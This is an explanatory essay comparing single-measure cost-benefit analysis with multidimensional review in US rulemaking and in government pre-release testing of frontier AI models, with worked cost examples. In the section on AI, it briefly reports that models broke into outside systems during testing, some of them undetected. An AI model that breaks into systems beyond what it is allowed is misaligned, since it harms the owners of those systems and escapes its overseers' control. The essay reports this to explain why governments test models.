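# Multidimensional review and simple cost-benefit review in the regulation of AI

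## What regulatory review is and the two forms it takes

Regulatory review is the examination of a proposed government rule before it takes effect. The agency proposing the rule describes in writing what it expects the rule to do, and an office outside the agency reads the description and can send the rule back. In the past few years governments have begun to examine AI models in a similar way before companies release them. Both kinds of reviewer have to weigh very different effects. A single rule may save lives, cost money and put some people out of work. Reviewers can convert these effects to one scale, usually money, and add them up, or they can set them side by side and judge them together.

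The Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis* traces the practice in the United States to 1975, when President Gerald Ford ordered agencies to write economic analyses of their major rules during a period of high inflation. President Ronald Reagan made the requirement permanent in 1981 and assigned the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House budget office, to check the analyses. OIRA is the best-known central review office, a body outside the regulating agency that checks the agency's analyses and can send its rules back.

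### From draft to binding rule

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, illustrates the system with a hypothetical example in *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2021). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to issue a rule to reduce fine particles in outdoor air. Congress must already have given it the authority to do so. Congress delegates such authority largely because agencies have the technical staff to settle details that a statute leaves open, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The resulting rule can bind people and courts as firmly as a statute does.

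EPA staff draft the rule and a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the expected effects of the rule and its alternatives. According to the Mercatus Center, a complete analysis describes the problem, the outcome the agency wants, and the other ways of achieving it, and includes a cost-benefit analysis (CBA) of each. A CBA adds up the gains and losses in money and compares them. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the Congressional Research Service notes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) that the impact analysis is broader and can include, for example, a study of who gains and who bears the costs. In Sunstein's example, the rule costs $900 million a year. It prevents 100 deaths, which the agency values at $10 million each, and illnesses worth another $350 million. The benefits of $1.35 billion exceed the costs by $450 million.

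The draft and the analysis then go to OIRA. Its staff check the quality of the analysis, though how well they do this is disputed. They also check whether the rule fits the president's policies and ask other departments for their views. The EPA then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. Agency staff must review the comments but need not change the draft. The final version goes back to OIRA. Once OIRA clears it, the agency publishes the rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose and replies to the comments. With some exceptions, the rule can take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

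People the rule harms can then sue. A federal court can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously, exceeded its statutory authority, violated the Constitution or skipped a procedure the law requires. Congress can also overturn a new rule by joint resolution.

### Executive Order 12866

OIRA's role in regulatory review rests on *Executive Order 12866*, which President Bill Clinton signed in September 1993 and which remains in force with amendments. Under the order, agencies must assess the costs and benefits of the available options, including not regulating. They should choose the option with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise, and they may regulate only on "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs." "Justify" is a looser word than "exceed". The order also counts costs and benefits that are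 hard to measure, and it lists equity and distributive impacts among the advantages an agency may weigh.

OIRA reviews only "significant" rules. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm, among other things, jobs, public health or the environment. It also qualifies if it may conflict with another agency's plans, change the budget for benefits and loans, or raise novel legal or policy issues. For rules in the first group, the agency must quantify costs and benefits as far as feasible and explain why it prefers its rule to the alternatives. President Biden raised the dollar threshold to $200 million in 2023, but it has since gone back down. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), the public list of drafts it is reviewing, uses the $100 million definition.

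Under the order, OIRA has 90 days to review most drafts. The budget director can extend that once by up to 30 days, and an agency head can also ask for more time. If the OIRA administrator returns a draft, the agency gets the reasons in writing. If OIRA and the agency cannot settle a dispute, the president or vice president decides. After publication, the agency must tell the public which changes OIRA suggested.

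For three decades, the White House's *Executive Order 12866* did not bind independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission, which Congress had partly shielded from presidential control. President Trump amended the order in February 2025 to cover them, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove the heads of such agencies at will, and they must now coordinate their rules with OIRA, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. Trump has told agencies to repeal ten rules for every new one, in addition to conducting the CBA.

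The order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch and gives no one a right to sue. A company therefore cannot go to court merely because OIRA let a poor analysis through, though it can still challenge the rule itself as arbitrary. The Congressional Research Service describes the analysis as one of several inputs to the decision, alongside the statute and the administration's political priorities.

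### One scale or several

Single-measure review reduces all impacts to one scale, such as money or expected deaths. The main example is cost-benefit analysis (CBA). In *Incommensurability and cost-benefit analysis*, Adler defines monetized CBA as a procedure that converts every benefit and cost into money and produces a single net amount, whose sign counts for or against the project. Multidimensional review reports and weighs several kinds of impact without first reducing them to one scale. *Reinventing Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2020), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, calls the two forms "one-dimensional" and "multi-dimensional", and other authors call the first "unidimensional".

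A little notation makes the difference exact. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on stand for the effects of a rule, each in its own unit: deaths prevented, jobs lost, dollars spent. A single-measure review fixes a weight w for each effect, positive for gains and negative for losses, and reports the total

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The rule passes if V is above zero, or if no alternative has a higher V. In the air example, the weight on a prevented death is $10 million. A multidimensional review reports the x's, and the person who decides weighs them together at the end, usually without writing down any w. Single-measure review can also cover many kinds of impact, but it converts them to a single measure. Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulatory tool* reports that Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, in their 2006 book, defined CBA as measuring "a plurality of aspects of human well-being" in money.

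Sunstein adds some facts to his air rule. Most of the people whose deaths it would prevent are over eighty. About 3,000 workers would lose their jobs, and the EPA thinks nearly all of them would find new ones fairly soon but has little data on this. The health gains would go disproportionately to poor communities and people of color. Standard practice leaves all of this out of the CBA, so the net benefit stays at $450 million. A multidimensional review would list each fact separately, alongside the deaths prevented and the dollar amounts, and the agency head would have to decide without a total.

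Most real procedures fall somewhere between the pure forms.

| Procedure | What the reviewer produces | Place on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBA | One net sum of money | Single-measure |
| CBA with notes on unquantified effects | A net sum, plus a written account of effects that have no price | Mostly single-measure; the notes can decide a close case |
| Scored checklist | Points on each of several criteria | In the middle: single-measure if the reviewer adds the points into one total, multidimensional if the scores stay apart |
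| The EU's integrated impact assessment | Economic, social and environmental effects of each option, some of them in money | Multidimensional, often with a partial CBA inside |
| Environmental impact statement | A description of what a project and its alternatives would do to the environment, with no need for a total | Multidimensional |

US rulemaking under Executive Order 12866 mostly belongs in the second row. Even there, people disagree about what should go into the sum. Circular A-4, the budget office's guidance to agencies on these analyses, dates from 2003. A 2023 draft revision seemed to encourage agencies to give a dollar more weight when it went to a poorer person, which would have included fairness in the total. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, recalls objecting to this as one of eight peer reviewers. He wanted agencies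 to report efficiency separately from the distribution of gains and losses, and to leave weighing the two to politics. The government adopted a revised circular in November 2023, withdrew it in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 text.

Governments also use several of these tools at once. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes guidance on policy appraisal, says they do so because different tools bring out different parts of the evidence, and because one tool can fill gaps when officials have done only a partial CBA.

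### Four costs of a review

Whatever its form, a review takes staff time and money and causes delay, which together are called its decision cost. A house buyer, for example, pays a surveyor and waits two weeks for the report, during which someone else may buy the house.

Error cost is the expected loss, in the statistical sense, from wrong decisions that a procedure produces even when people apply it in good faith. The surveyor, for example, may be honest and careful and still miss a cracked drain under the patio. If one survey in fifty misses a fault that costs $20,000 to repair, the error cost is $400 per survey, averaged over all fifty.

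Shirking, which some authors call slack, means that an agency puts less effort into its analysis than the task deserves, like a surveyor who inspects a roof from the pavement to avoid fetching the ladder from the van. Drift, or bias, means that an agency pursues its own policy aims in place of the ones that Congress or the president set for it, like a surveyor who works hard but exaggerates the damp because a cousin also wants the house.

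The expected losses from shirking and drift are together called agency cost. The name comes from the economist's word "agent", which means anyone who acts on someone else's behalf, so the surveyor is an agent just as the EPA is. *Rethinking cost-benefit analysis*, by Adler and Posner, also defends CBA in terms of these costs, as a decision procedure to be judged by its total cost.

### A rule about AI and an AI model

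Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and which models qualify changes quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Governments want to look at such models early mainly because of what they can do to computer systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to only about 50 organizations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a skill that helps defenders patch flaws as well as attackers use them. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, and some of the organizations affected never noticed, according to PYMNTS's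 *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. If a government learns of such an ability before release, it can warn hospitals and banks or ask the developer to hold the model back.

"Reviewing AI" can mean reviewing a rule about AI or reviewing a model, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring every developer of large models to report security breaches within three days. The rule would apply to all such developers until someone repealed it, and it would go through the same steps as the air rule: the department would do the analysis, OIRA would check it, the public would comment, and a court might make the final decision.

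In a pre-release review, a government examines a single AI model from one company to judge whether it should be released now, later, with more safeguards, or to fewer customers. The developer usually runs the first tests, and government specialists then run their own. In Britain these specialists work at the AI Security Institute, which has typically tested leading models before their public release. In the United States they work for federal agencies, and developers share models with those agencies voluntarily under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The two governments do not always see the same models. ITPro cites reports that in September 2026 the White House asked two companies to withhold their new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them.

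It is much less clear who reviews the work of those who test a model. Executive Order 12866 defines a rule as an agency statement "of general applicability and future effect", so OIRA would ordinarily not review a verdict on a single model. The White House finalized its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the testers had followed their instructions. A separate voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, from late September, leaves enforcement to the developers and does not require them to publish their audit results, PYMNTS reports.

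A single rule can also involve both kinds of review. If an agency wrote a rule requiring pre-release testing, OIRA would review the rule once, and the testers would review each model it covered.

Both forms of review involve a choice between one scale and several. The Commerce Department could assess its reporting rule entirely in dollars, or it could list compliance costs, security gains and the effect on small developers separately. A model's examiners could estimate only expected deaths, or they could assess its hacking skill, knowledge of dangerous biology and value to medicine separately. Using several scales lets reviewers catch effects that a single scale misses, but it takes more work, is harder for an outsider to verify, and gives reviewers more room to make mistakes, shirk and drift.

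## How the costs of a review procedure are added up

Adler and Posner, both law professors, published their defense of CBA in a 1999 article and expanded it in their 2006 book. In 1999, agencies were using CBA more than ever, even though its reputation among American academics was at its worst. The academics complained that CBA sometimes favors morally wrong projects. Adler and Posner agreed, but thought agencies should usually use it anyway. Their reasons also provide a way to compare any two forms of review.

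### Why a flawed procedure can be worth using

The argument starts by separating a moral standard, which is an account of what makes one outcome better than another, from a decision procedure, which is a method for finding the better outcome. A bank lends on credit scores because they are cheap to get and predict repayment fairly well, not because it thinks a high score is good in itself. A few bad loans are no reason to stop using the scores unless some other method would do better. Hoffman and O'Shea (2002), in *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?*, call the choice of standard the moral question and the choice of procedure the practical question. They add that people with different moral views can sometimes agree on a procedure, because one measure may be a proxy for several goals.

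Economists had mostly answered the moral question in one of two ways. Under the Pareto principle, a project is good if someone gains and nobody loses, but almost every government project hurts somebody. Under the Kaldor-Hicks principle, a project is good if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Adler and Posner reject both as defenses of CBA. Their standard is overall well-being, which improves when the gains to some people outweigh the losses to others. They treat well-being as one moral consideration among several, so rights or fairness can override it.

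CBA is then a rough measure of well-being. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Time*, a comment on a judge's defense of CBA, describes it as relatively cheap, accurate and transparent. It will still sometimes be wrong, but agencies should use it if its total cost, from bad outcomes and from running the procedure, is lower than that of the alternatives.

The 1999 article names several alternatives to CBA. In risk-risk analysis, an agency compares the risks a rule removes with the risks it creates. In feasibility-based assessment, it asks for as much protection as an industry can manage. In direct interpersonal comparison, officials judge how much better or worse off people would be, without using prices. Adler and Posner expect all of these to cost more than CBA, as long as agencies use CBA properly. Their book also discusses safety maximization, which the Food and Drug Administration uses, according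 to the review in Issues in Science and Technology. They concede that a project can pass a cost-benefit test and still reduce well-being, but they think a project that has passed only a safety test is more likely to do so.

That argument works well against safety maximization, which ignores most of what people care about, but less well against multidimensional review, which can cover everything in a CBA and more. The case for CBA over multidimensional review has to rest on effort and oversight. The book argues that CBA lets agencies take account of most effects on well-being without an impossible burden, and that it helps citizens and elected officials see when an agency is pursuing its own aims. In the article's abstract, Adler and Posner similarly argue that CBA constrains agencies that might otherwise judge projects improperly. But these advantages depend on the agency, and one with able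 staff and a strict overseer might do better without a single total.

Amy Sinden, Douglas Kysar and David Driesen criticized the book and preferred feasibility analysis. Adler and Posner (2009), in *New foundations of cost–benefit analysis*, replied that some of the criticisms rested on misunderstandings and that no reasonable procedure could satisfy the rest. This reply follows from the total-cost test, under which a flaw in cost–benefit analysis matters only if some available alternative does better.

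### When agencies should adjust CBA or drop it

The defense covers only CBA that agencies use "in the right way". Adler and Posner say agencies should modify it, or sometimes abandon it, when the people affected have very unequal wealth, are poorly informed about the project, or have preferences that for some other reason do not match what is good for them.

Unequal wealth matters because analysts usually measure a gain by what a person would pay for it, and a rich person can pay more. Suppose a rule is worth $100 to a poor household and costs a rich one $110. Plain CBA shows a loss of $10. If a dollar does three times as much good for the poor household, the weighted gain is $300, and the rule is clearly worthwhile. To deal with problematic preferences, the book proposes "laundering", which means correcting or ignoring some of them. It would leave out preferences that rest on moral views,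 for example. Richard Morgenstern's review in Issues in Science and Technology illustrates this with an Alaskan coastline, where a distant person's wish to keep it pristine might count for less than a local resident's wish for an oil job. Morgenstern also complains that the book gives few specifics about the wealth correction.

How far to adjust depends partly on how competent the agency is and how well elected politicians can monitor it, because officials can choose each weight and each laundered preference to suit themselves. An adjustment can make a careful agency's analysis more accurate, but it can also give a biased agency more room to depart from what those politicians want.

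In some areas CBA may be the wrong tool. One is taxes and welfare payments, where moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one shows no net benefit in a CBA even though it probably raises well-being. Another may be rules about deadly risks. Few people would agree to be killed for any sum, so analysts ask what people would accept for a small risk of death and add up the answers. Adler gives an example in which 1,000 people each face a one-in-1,000 risk, one of them will die, and the correct value of that death is $2 million. Each person would want about $2,002, for a total of $2.002 million. The total is close to the correct value only because he assumes that everyone would lose equally by dying and that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If many millions of people would each require no compensation for a minuscule risk, the analyst would record a cost of zero even though one of them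 was certain to die. The economist and philosopher John Broome had objected to the method on similar grounds in 1978. Adler thought nobody had answered Broome satisfactorily and offered only a first sketch of an answer.

In *A Better Calculus for Regulators* (2017), Adler later proposed moving from CBA to a social welfare function. This formula gives each person a well-being score and combines the scores, often with extra weight for people who are worse off. His latest book applies the function to rules that reduce deaths, according to Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026). The approach is still single-measure review, since it produces one number, though not in dollars.

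### The three terms, and how to avoid counting a loss twice

The 1999 article counts bad outcomes and procedural costs. It is useful to split the bad outcomes by cause, because a better method reduces honest mistakes while better supervision reduces shirking and drift. The sum then has three terms:

total cost = error cost + decision cost + agency cost

Each term is an average per decision, in the same unit, and the procedure with the lowest total is the best.

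The main danger is counting the same loss as both an error cost and an agency cost, when it can only be one of them. Suppose the EPA issues a rule that does $30 million in net harm because the agency gave too little weight to job losses. If the review procedure did not include job losses, the $30 million is an error cost. If the procedure required a study of jobs and the staff reused an old one to save time, it is an agency cost.

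Losses from wrong decisions often include both error cost and agency cost. An analyst can separate the two by imagining the same procedure run by diligent staff with no aims of their own. Their expected loss from wrong decisions is the error cost. The actual staff's expected loss will usually be higher, and the difference is the agency cost. If diligent staff would lose $60 million per decision on average and the actual staff lose $110 million, the error cost is $60 million and the agency cost is $50 million. An analyst who divides the loss incorrectly still gets the right total of $110 million, but may recommend the wrong remedy.

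Delay can also cause double counting. If people fall ill while a good rule waits for review, the analyst should count that loss as a decision cost and not also as an error cost. The salaries of a central review office are a decision cost too, while any improvement in the agency's behavior lowers agency cost. Shirking saves staff time, which lowers decision cost, so a careless review can look better than it is to anyone who checks only that cost.

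### Wrongly intervening and wrongly abstaining

A reviewer can approve an intervention that does more harm than good, or turn down one that would have done more good than harm. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies this distinction to AI. Wrongly blocking an innovation is a type-I error, and wrongly allowing one is a type-II error. Both belong in the error cost:

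error cost = (chance of real harm × chance of missing it × cost of a miss) + (chance of no real harm × chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm)

For example, suppose one proposed rule in five addresses a serious harm, failing to act on such a harm costs $1,000 million, and an unnecessary rule costs $250 million. Suppose also that a single-measure review misses 40% of the real harms and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. Its average error cost per proposed rule is $80 million from misses plus $20 million from false alarms, or $100 million. A multidimensional review that misses only 20%, with the same rate of false alarms, has an error cost of $60 million. But a reviewer who looks at more kinds of impact may also find more reasons to worry. If the false alarm rate doubled to 20%, the error cost would rise to $80 million, halving the advantage over the single-measure review.

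The two kinds of error also determine how much evidence a reviewer should demand before intervening. Kaivanto takes the answer from signal detection theory, a statistical method for choosing a cutoff when the evidence is noisy. The reviewer estimates how many times likelier the evidence would be if the product were harmful than if it were harmless. Intervention is the better choice when that number exceeds

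(chance harmless ÷ chance harmful) × (cost of wrongly intervening ÷ cost of wrongly abstaining)

where each cost is measured against the correct decision. Suppose nine products in ten are harmless and blocking a harmless one costs $20 million. If releasing a harmful one costs $60 million, the threshold is 9 × 20/60 = 3, and the reviewer should block only if the evidence is at least three times likelier for a harmful product. If releasing a harmful one costs $600 million, the threshold falls to 0.3. The reviewer should then block even on evidence that leans somewhat toward safety.

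If tests carry no information, meaning that the evidence is equally likely either way, the decision depends only on the prior odds and the costs. Kaivanto argues that people who distrust the science believe they are in this position, so groups with different views of the costs end up polarized. When the expected costs of the two errors are neither very unequal nor fully known, he recommends waiting and monitoring. A small, time-limited trial, which regulators call a sandbox, can keep the costs of mistakes low while they learn more. He thinks this can work for particular applications of general-purpose AI models, but not for the models themselves.

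### A worked comparison

The figures in this table are invented and are in millions of dollars per decision. The error costs are the $100 million and $60 million from the example above. Multidimensional review has a much higher agency cost because judgments are harder for an outsider to redo than calculations, which makes shirking and drift harder to detect.

| Procedure | Error | Decision | Review office | Agency | Total | Total at ten times the stakes |
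|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-measure, no office | 100 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 112 | 1,102 |
| Multidimensional, no office | 60 | 15 | 0 | 50 | 125 | 1,115 |
| Single-measure, with office | 100 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 112 | 1,057 |
| Multidimensional, with office | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 820 |

Without a review office, single-measure review is cheaper by $13 million, although it makes far more costly errors. An office that costs $5 million per decision reverses the ranking, because it saves $30 million in agency costs under multidimensional review but only $5 million under single-measure review.

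The ranking would change even if the office worked less well than this. Multidimensional review with an office is cheaper than single-measure review as long as its agency cost is below $32 million, so the office has to remove more than $18 million of the original $50 million. How much real offices remove is an empirical question. The doubling of false alarms would raise the total for multidimensional review with an office from $100 million to $120 million, making single-measure review cheaper again.

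The choice of procedure thus depends on the institutions around it. Lewis Kornhauser, a legal scholar whom Hoffman and O'Shea quote, likewise thinks the moral case for CBA depends on how it works within the wider system of government.

### Why high stakes alone do not settle the choice

The procedure with fewer errors is not always better, even when a mistake could be very costly. In the last column, error and agency costs are multiplied by ten and the other costs are unchanged. Single-measure review is still $13 million cheaper without an office, but multidimensional review is $237 million cheaper with one.

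The reason is that higher stakes also make shirking and drift more expensive. Without an office, multidimensional review saves $40 million in error cost and adds $40 million in agency cost. These cancel out at any level of stakes, leaving only the extra $13 million in decision cost. More generally, if both kinds of loss grow by a factor S, multidimensional review is cheaper when

S × (error cost saved − agency cost added) > extra decision cost

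With an office, multidimensional review saves $40 million in error cost and adds only $15 million in agency cost compared with simple cost-benefit review. The net gain is $25 million, and it grows with the stakes. If the agency cost of multidimensional review without an office were $55 million instead of $50 million, higher stakes would increase its disadvantage from $18 million to $63 million.

As the stakes rise, the cost of staff time matters less, and the comparison increasingly depends on whether the errors avoided outweigh the extra shirking and drift. In practice, the two losses might not grow at the same rate. A decision worth billions attracts more lobbying, which could increase drift, but it also attracts journalists and rival experts, who could reduce it.

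### Objections to the sum

The objection that adding up these costs is itself a cost-benefit test, and so assumes what it is meant to prove, is partly right. Estimating the error term requires a standard for calling a decision wrong. If that standard is net monetary benefit, a correctly executed CBA can never produce a wrong decision on the available facts, and multidimensional review can only do as well or worse. Adler and Posner avoid this problem by measuring errors against overall well-being, which a CBA can get wrong. With an independent standard like this, comparing procedures by a single total does not guarantee a result in favor of single-measure review, as the office example shows. It can therefore be reasonable to choose multidimensional review on the basis of a single total.

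Critics of CBA often use a similar test. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that the costs of CBA outweigh its benefits, at least as agencies currently practice it. Legal Planet argues that a one-dimensional measure is a poor tool for helping officials make better decisions.

In practice, people rarely measure these terms. Decision cost is the easiest to measure. Adler and Posner report that the EPA had spent tens of millions of dollars on CBA in the fifteen years before their 1999 article. Measuring error cost requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and measuring agency cost requires knowing what honest and diligent officials would have done. Scholars therefore disagree about even the rough size of these terms. Shapiro and Schroeder (2019) think CBA of health, safety and environmental rules is too inaccurate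 to be useful. Except where the law requires CBA, they would replace it with a process of reasoned discussion, which they call transparent. Adler and Posner also claim transparency as one of the main advantages of CBA.

The best reply is that a comparison may not need exact figures. If the other figures in the example are right, an official who believes only that the office would remove between $25 million and $40 million of agency cost can already choose. Without the sum, the official would still have to guess at the same quantities, only less openly. Herman Leonard and Richard Zeckhauser, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, say that dishonest people can misuse CBA, but that what matters is whether other procedures are easier to misuse. Still, when the plausible ranges are wide enough to reverse the ranking, the sum does not justify a confident choice.

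The hardest objection is that some losses cannot be traded against money or staff time. Kaivanto calls the values behind this view protected values. Comparing expected costs requires what decision theorists call continuity, which means that for any good, middling and terrible outcomes, some gamble between the good and the terrible one must be exactly as attractive as the middling one. A person who thinks the terrible outcome is infinitely bad will reject every such gamble, however small the risk. For that person, any chance of the terrible outcome makes the total expected cost infinite, so the other costs no longer matter.

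One reply follows Adler, who limits CBA to tracking well-being and wants separate procedures for rights and fair distribution. A government could similarly rule out review procedures that violate a right, then compare the total costs of the rest. The other reply is that an infinite price may come from the unit of measurement. Broome gives the example of measuring projects in roses. No number of roses would compensate anyone for a major loss, so many good projects would appear to have infinite costs. Money may likewise be too small a unit for measuring death, but this does not show that a life has infinite value. People regularly accept small risks of death, for example when they drive to work.

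Neither reply helps when people disagree about which values are protected. The strictest version of the precautionary principle that Kaivanto describes requires regulators to block a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. The strictest version of the innovation principle forbids them to let speculative harms hold back the benefits of AI. The first in effect puts an infinite cost on wrongly allowing a technology, and the second puts an infinite cost on wrongly blocking one. People who hold these views will therefore disagree about the same AI system even if they accept the same evidence.

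## Where a single money measure goes wrong

Careful and honest officials can still arrive at a wrong total in a cost-benefit analysis. The mistakes enter at particular steps of the calculation, and most can be partly fixed without giving up the single number. Sunstein's air rule, which costs $900 million a year and brings benefits of $1.35 billion, can illustrate these steps.

### The steps of the calculation

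The analyst starts with a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. If old power plants were going to close anyway, the analyst can't count the resulting cleaner air as a benefit of the rule. If 40% of the health gains would have happened anyway, the benefits fall to $810 million a year and, if the costs stay the same, the costs exceed them by $90 million.

Next the analyst lists the options, because a rule that passes the test may still be worse than another option. A looser limit that cost $400 million and brought $1 billion in benefits would have a net benefit of $600 million, compared with $450 million for the rule in the example. For each option, the analyst predicts how many factories will install filters, how far particle levels will fall, and how many fewer people will become ill or die.

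Then each effect needs a money value. Filters and labor have market prices, but a lower risk of death usually does not. Agencies use the value per statistical life (VSL):

VSL = what a person would pay for a small cut in the risk of death ÷ the size of the cut

If people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, because 100,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists estimate the VSL from surveys and from the extra wages that workers get in dangerous jobs.

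US agencies normally use one VSL for everyone. Most of the people the air rule would save are over eighty, so an analyst might prefer to value years of life instead. If the $10 million VSL represents 40 remaining years, each year is worth $250,000. Someone with six years left then counts for $1.5 million, and the rule's benefits fall to $500 million, well below its cost. The arithmetic is correct either way, but choosing whether to count lives or years is a moral decision, and a reader who sees only the total will not know it was made.

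The last step is to combine effects that occur in different years. Money available now can earn a return, and most people would rather have a benefit sooner, so analysts discount later effects. The net present value is

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0, 1, 2, …, T

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate and T is the last year counted. Agencies do not always go through all the years. Another former head of OIRA, Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, complains that the EPA analyzed its fine-particle standards with partial estimates for 2032 and beyond. By then firms would have paid for their equipment and the health gains would be near their peak, so the snapshot flatters the rule.

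### Effects left without a number

An effect without a price adds nothing to the total, however large it is. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) takes a figure for how often this happens from a White House budget office report. Of 30 major rules that the office reviewed in fiscal 2023, 11 (36.7%) "did not quantify either costs or benefits." This could mean that the 11 rules had no figures at all, or that each lacked figures on at least one side. The 30 exclude transfer rules, which mainly move federal money between groups. The percentage counts rules rather than effects, so it doesn't show how many benefits went unpriced in the other 19.

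Regulators sometimes lack the data to put a money value on an effect, and some effects are hard to price at all. In *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein gives the examples of privacy, preventing discrimination, and stopping insurers from refusing people who are already ill. A 2011 order by President Obama lets agencies consider such values, including "human dignity", where the law permits.

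Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, Chicago law professors quoted in The Regulatory Review, argue that unpriced benefits may lead to both too little and too much regulation. An agency will reject some good rules if it counts these benefits as zero, but it can approve almost anything if it simply asserts that they exceed the costs.

Masur and Posner favor a Bayesian repair, in which the agency starts with a rough estimate and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose a privacy rule costs $45 million. Similar rules in the past brought benefits of about $40 million, with a standard deviation of $30 million. A new survey suggests $100 million, but with a standard deviation of $60 million. The standard formula weights each estimate by one over its variance, so the older evidence counts four times as much as the survey:

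(4 × 40 + 1 × 100) ÷ 5 = $52 million

The rule now passes narrowly, but it would have failed by the full $45 million if the benefit had been left blank. The starting estimate is the weak point, because there may be no similar rules for a new kind of harm, and the agency then has to guess. Leaving the effect out is also a guess, because it sets the benefit at zero. An agency unwilling to guess can use break-even analysis, which calculates how large the missing benefit would have to be to cover the cost.

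### Willingness to pay rises with wealth

Suppose a city can clean up the air in one of two neighborhoods, each with 1,000 households, for $250,000. The health gains would be identical, but households in the rich neighborhood would pay up to $400 each for the cleanup and those in the poor one up to $150. Cleaning up the rich neighborhood passes a cost-benefit test because the benefits are valued at $400,000, while cleaning up the poor one fails because they are valued at $150,000. Using the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor avoids this problem for deaths, but not for noise, travel time or anything else that analysts value by what the affected people would pay.

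Distributional weights are the usual repair. The analyst multiplies each household's gains and losses by

weight = (median income ÷ household income)^ε

where ε measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 put ε at 1.4. A household with half the median income then gets a weight of about 2.6, and one with twice the median gets 0.38. If those are the incomes in the two neighborhoods, the poor one's benefit becomes about $396,000 and the rich one's about $152,000. If people on median incomes pay for the work, the ranking reverses and only the poor neighborhood gets its cleanup.

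Dudley thinks the official guidance should not include weights. She sees no scientific basis for comparing how much a dollar means to different people. She adds that a struggling family might value cleaner air less than a wealthy one does and would probably prefer the cash. She also cites the economist Arnold Harberger, who warned in 1978 that large weights let very wasteful projects pass. With ε at 1.4, a policy could take $48 from a household with four times the median income, deliver $1 to one with a quarter of it, and still show a gain.

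Harberger's point is a good reason to distrust extreme weights. The point about cash is weaker, because an environmental agency usually has no cash to hand out. Counting every dollar equally also involves a moral judgment, although a more familiar one. Dudley, like Cordes, would have agencies report the distribution separately. This is more transparent than weighting, but it gives up the single total on any rule where fairness matters.

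### Uncertain forecasts

Economists speak of risk when they can put probabilities on the outcomes and of uncertainty when they cannot. Sunstein was involved in estimating the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide, where there was a good deal of both. In 2010 a government working group settled on $21.40, with a range from $4.70 to $64.90. Three years later, with newer models that put more emphasis on rising seas, the central value was about $36.

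A hypothetical rule that costs $300 million and prevents 10 million tons of emissions would lose $86 million if each ton is valued at $21.40, and gain $60 million at $36. Across the full range of 2010 values per ton, the result runs from a loss of $253 million to a gain of $349 million. Reporting that range is the simplest repair, and it at least lets the reader see that the central figure does not settle whether the benefits exceed the costs.

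A range can also show whether more research is worthwhile. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be $21.40 or $36. The average benefit is $287 million, so the agency should reject the rule. If a study could reveal the true value before the decision, there would be a 50% chance that the agency would approve the rule, with a net benefit of $60 million. The study is therefore worth up to $30 million, less any harm from the delay. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies should consider such research when uncertainty could change the conclusion.

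The best-known check on agencies' forecasts is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson. It compares predicted with actual compliance costs for 28 rules. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only 3. But their estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of one filter, were often accurate for EPA and workplace-safety rules, and the errors went in both directions about equally. Agencies consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, partly because firms found cheaper methods than expected.

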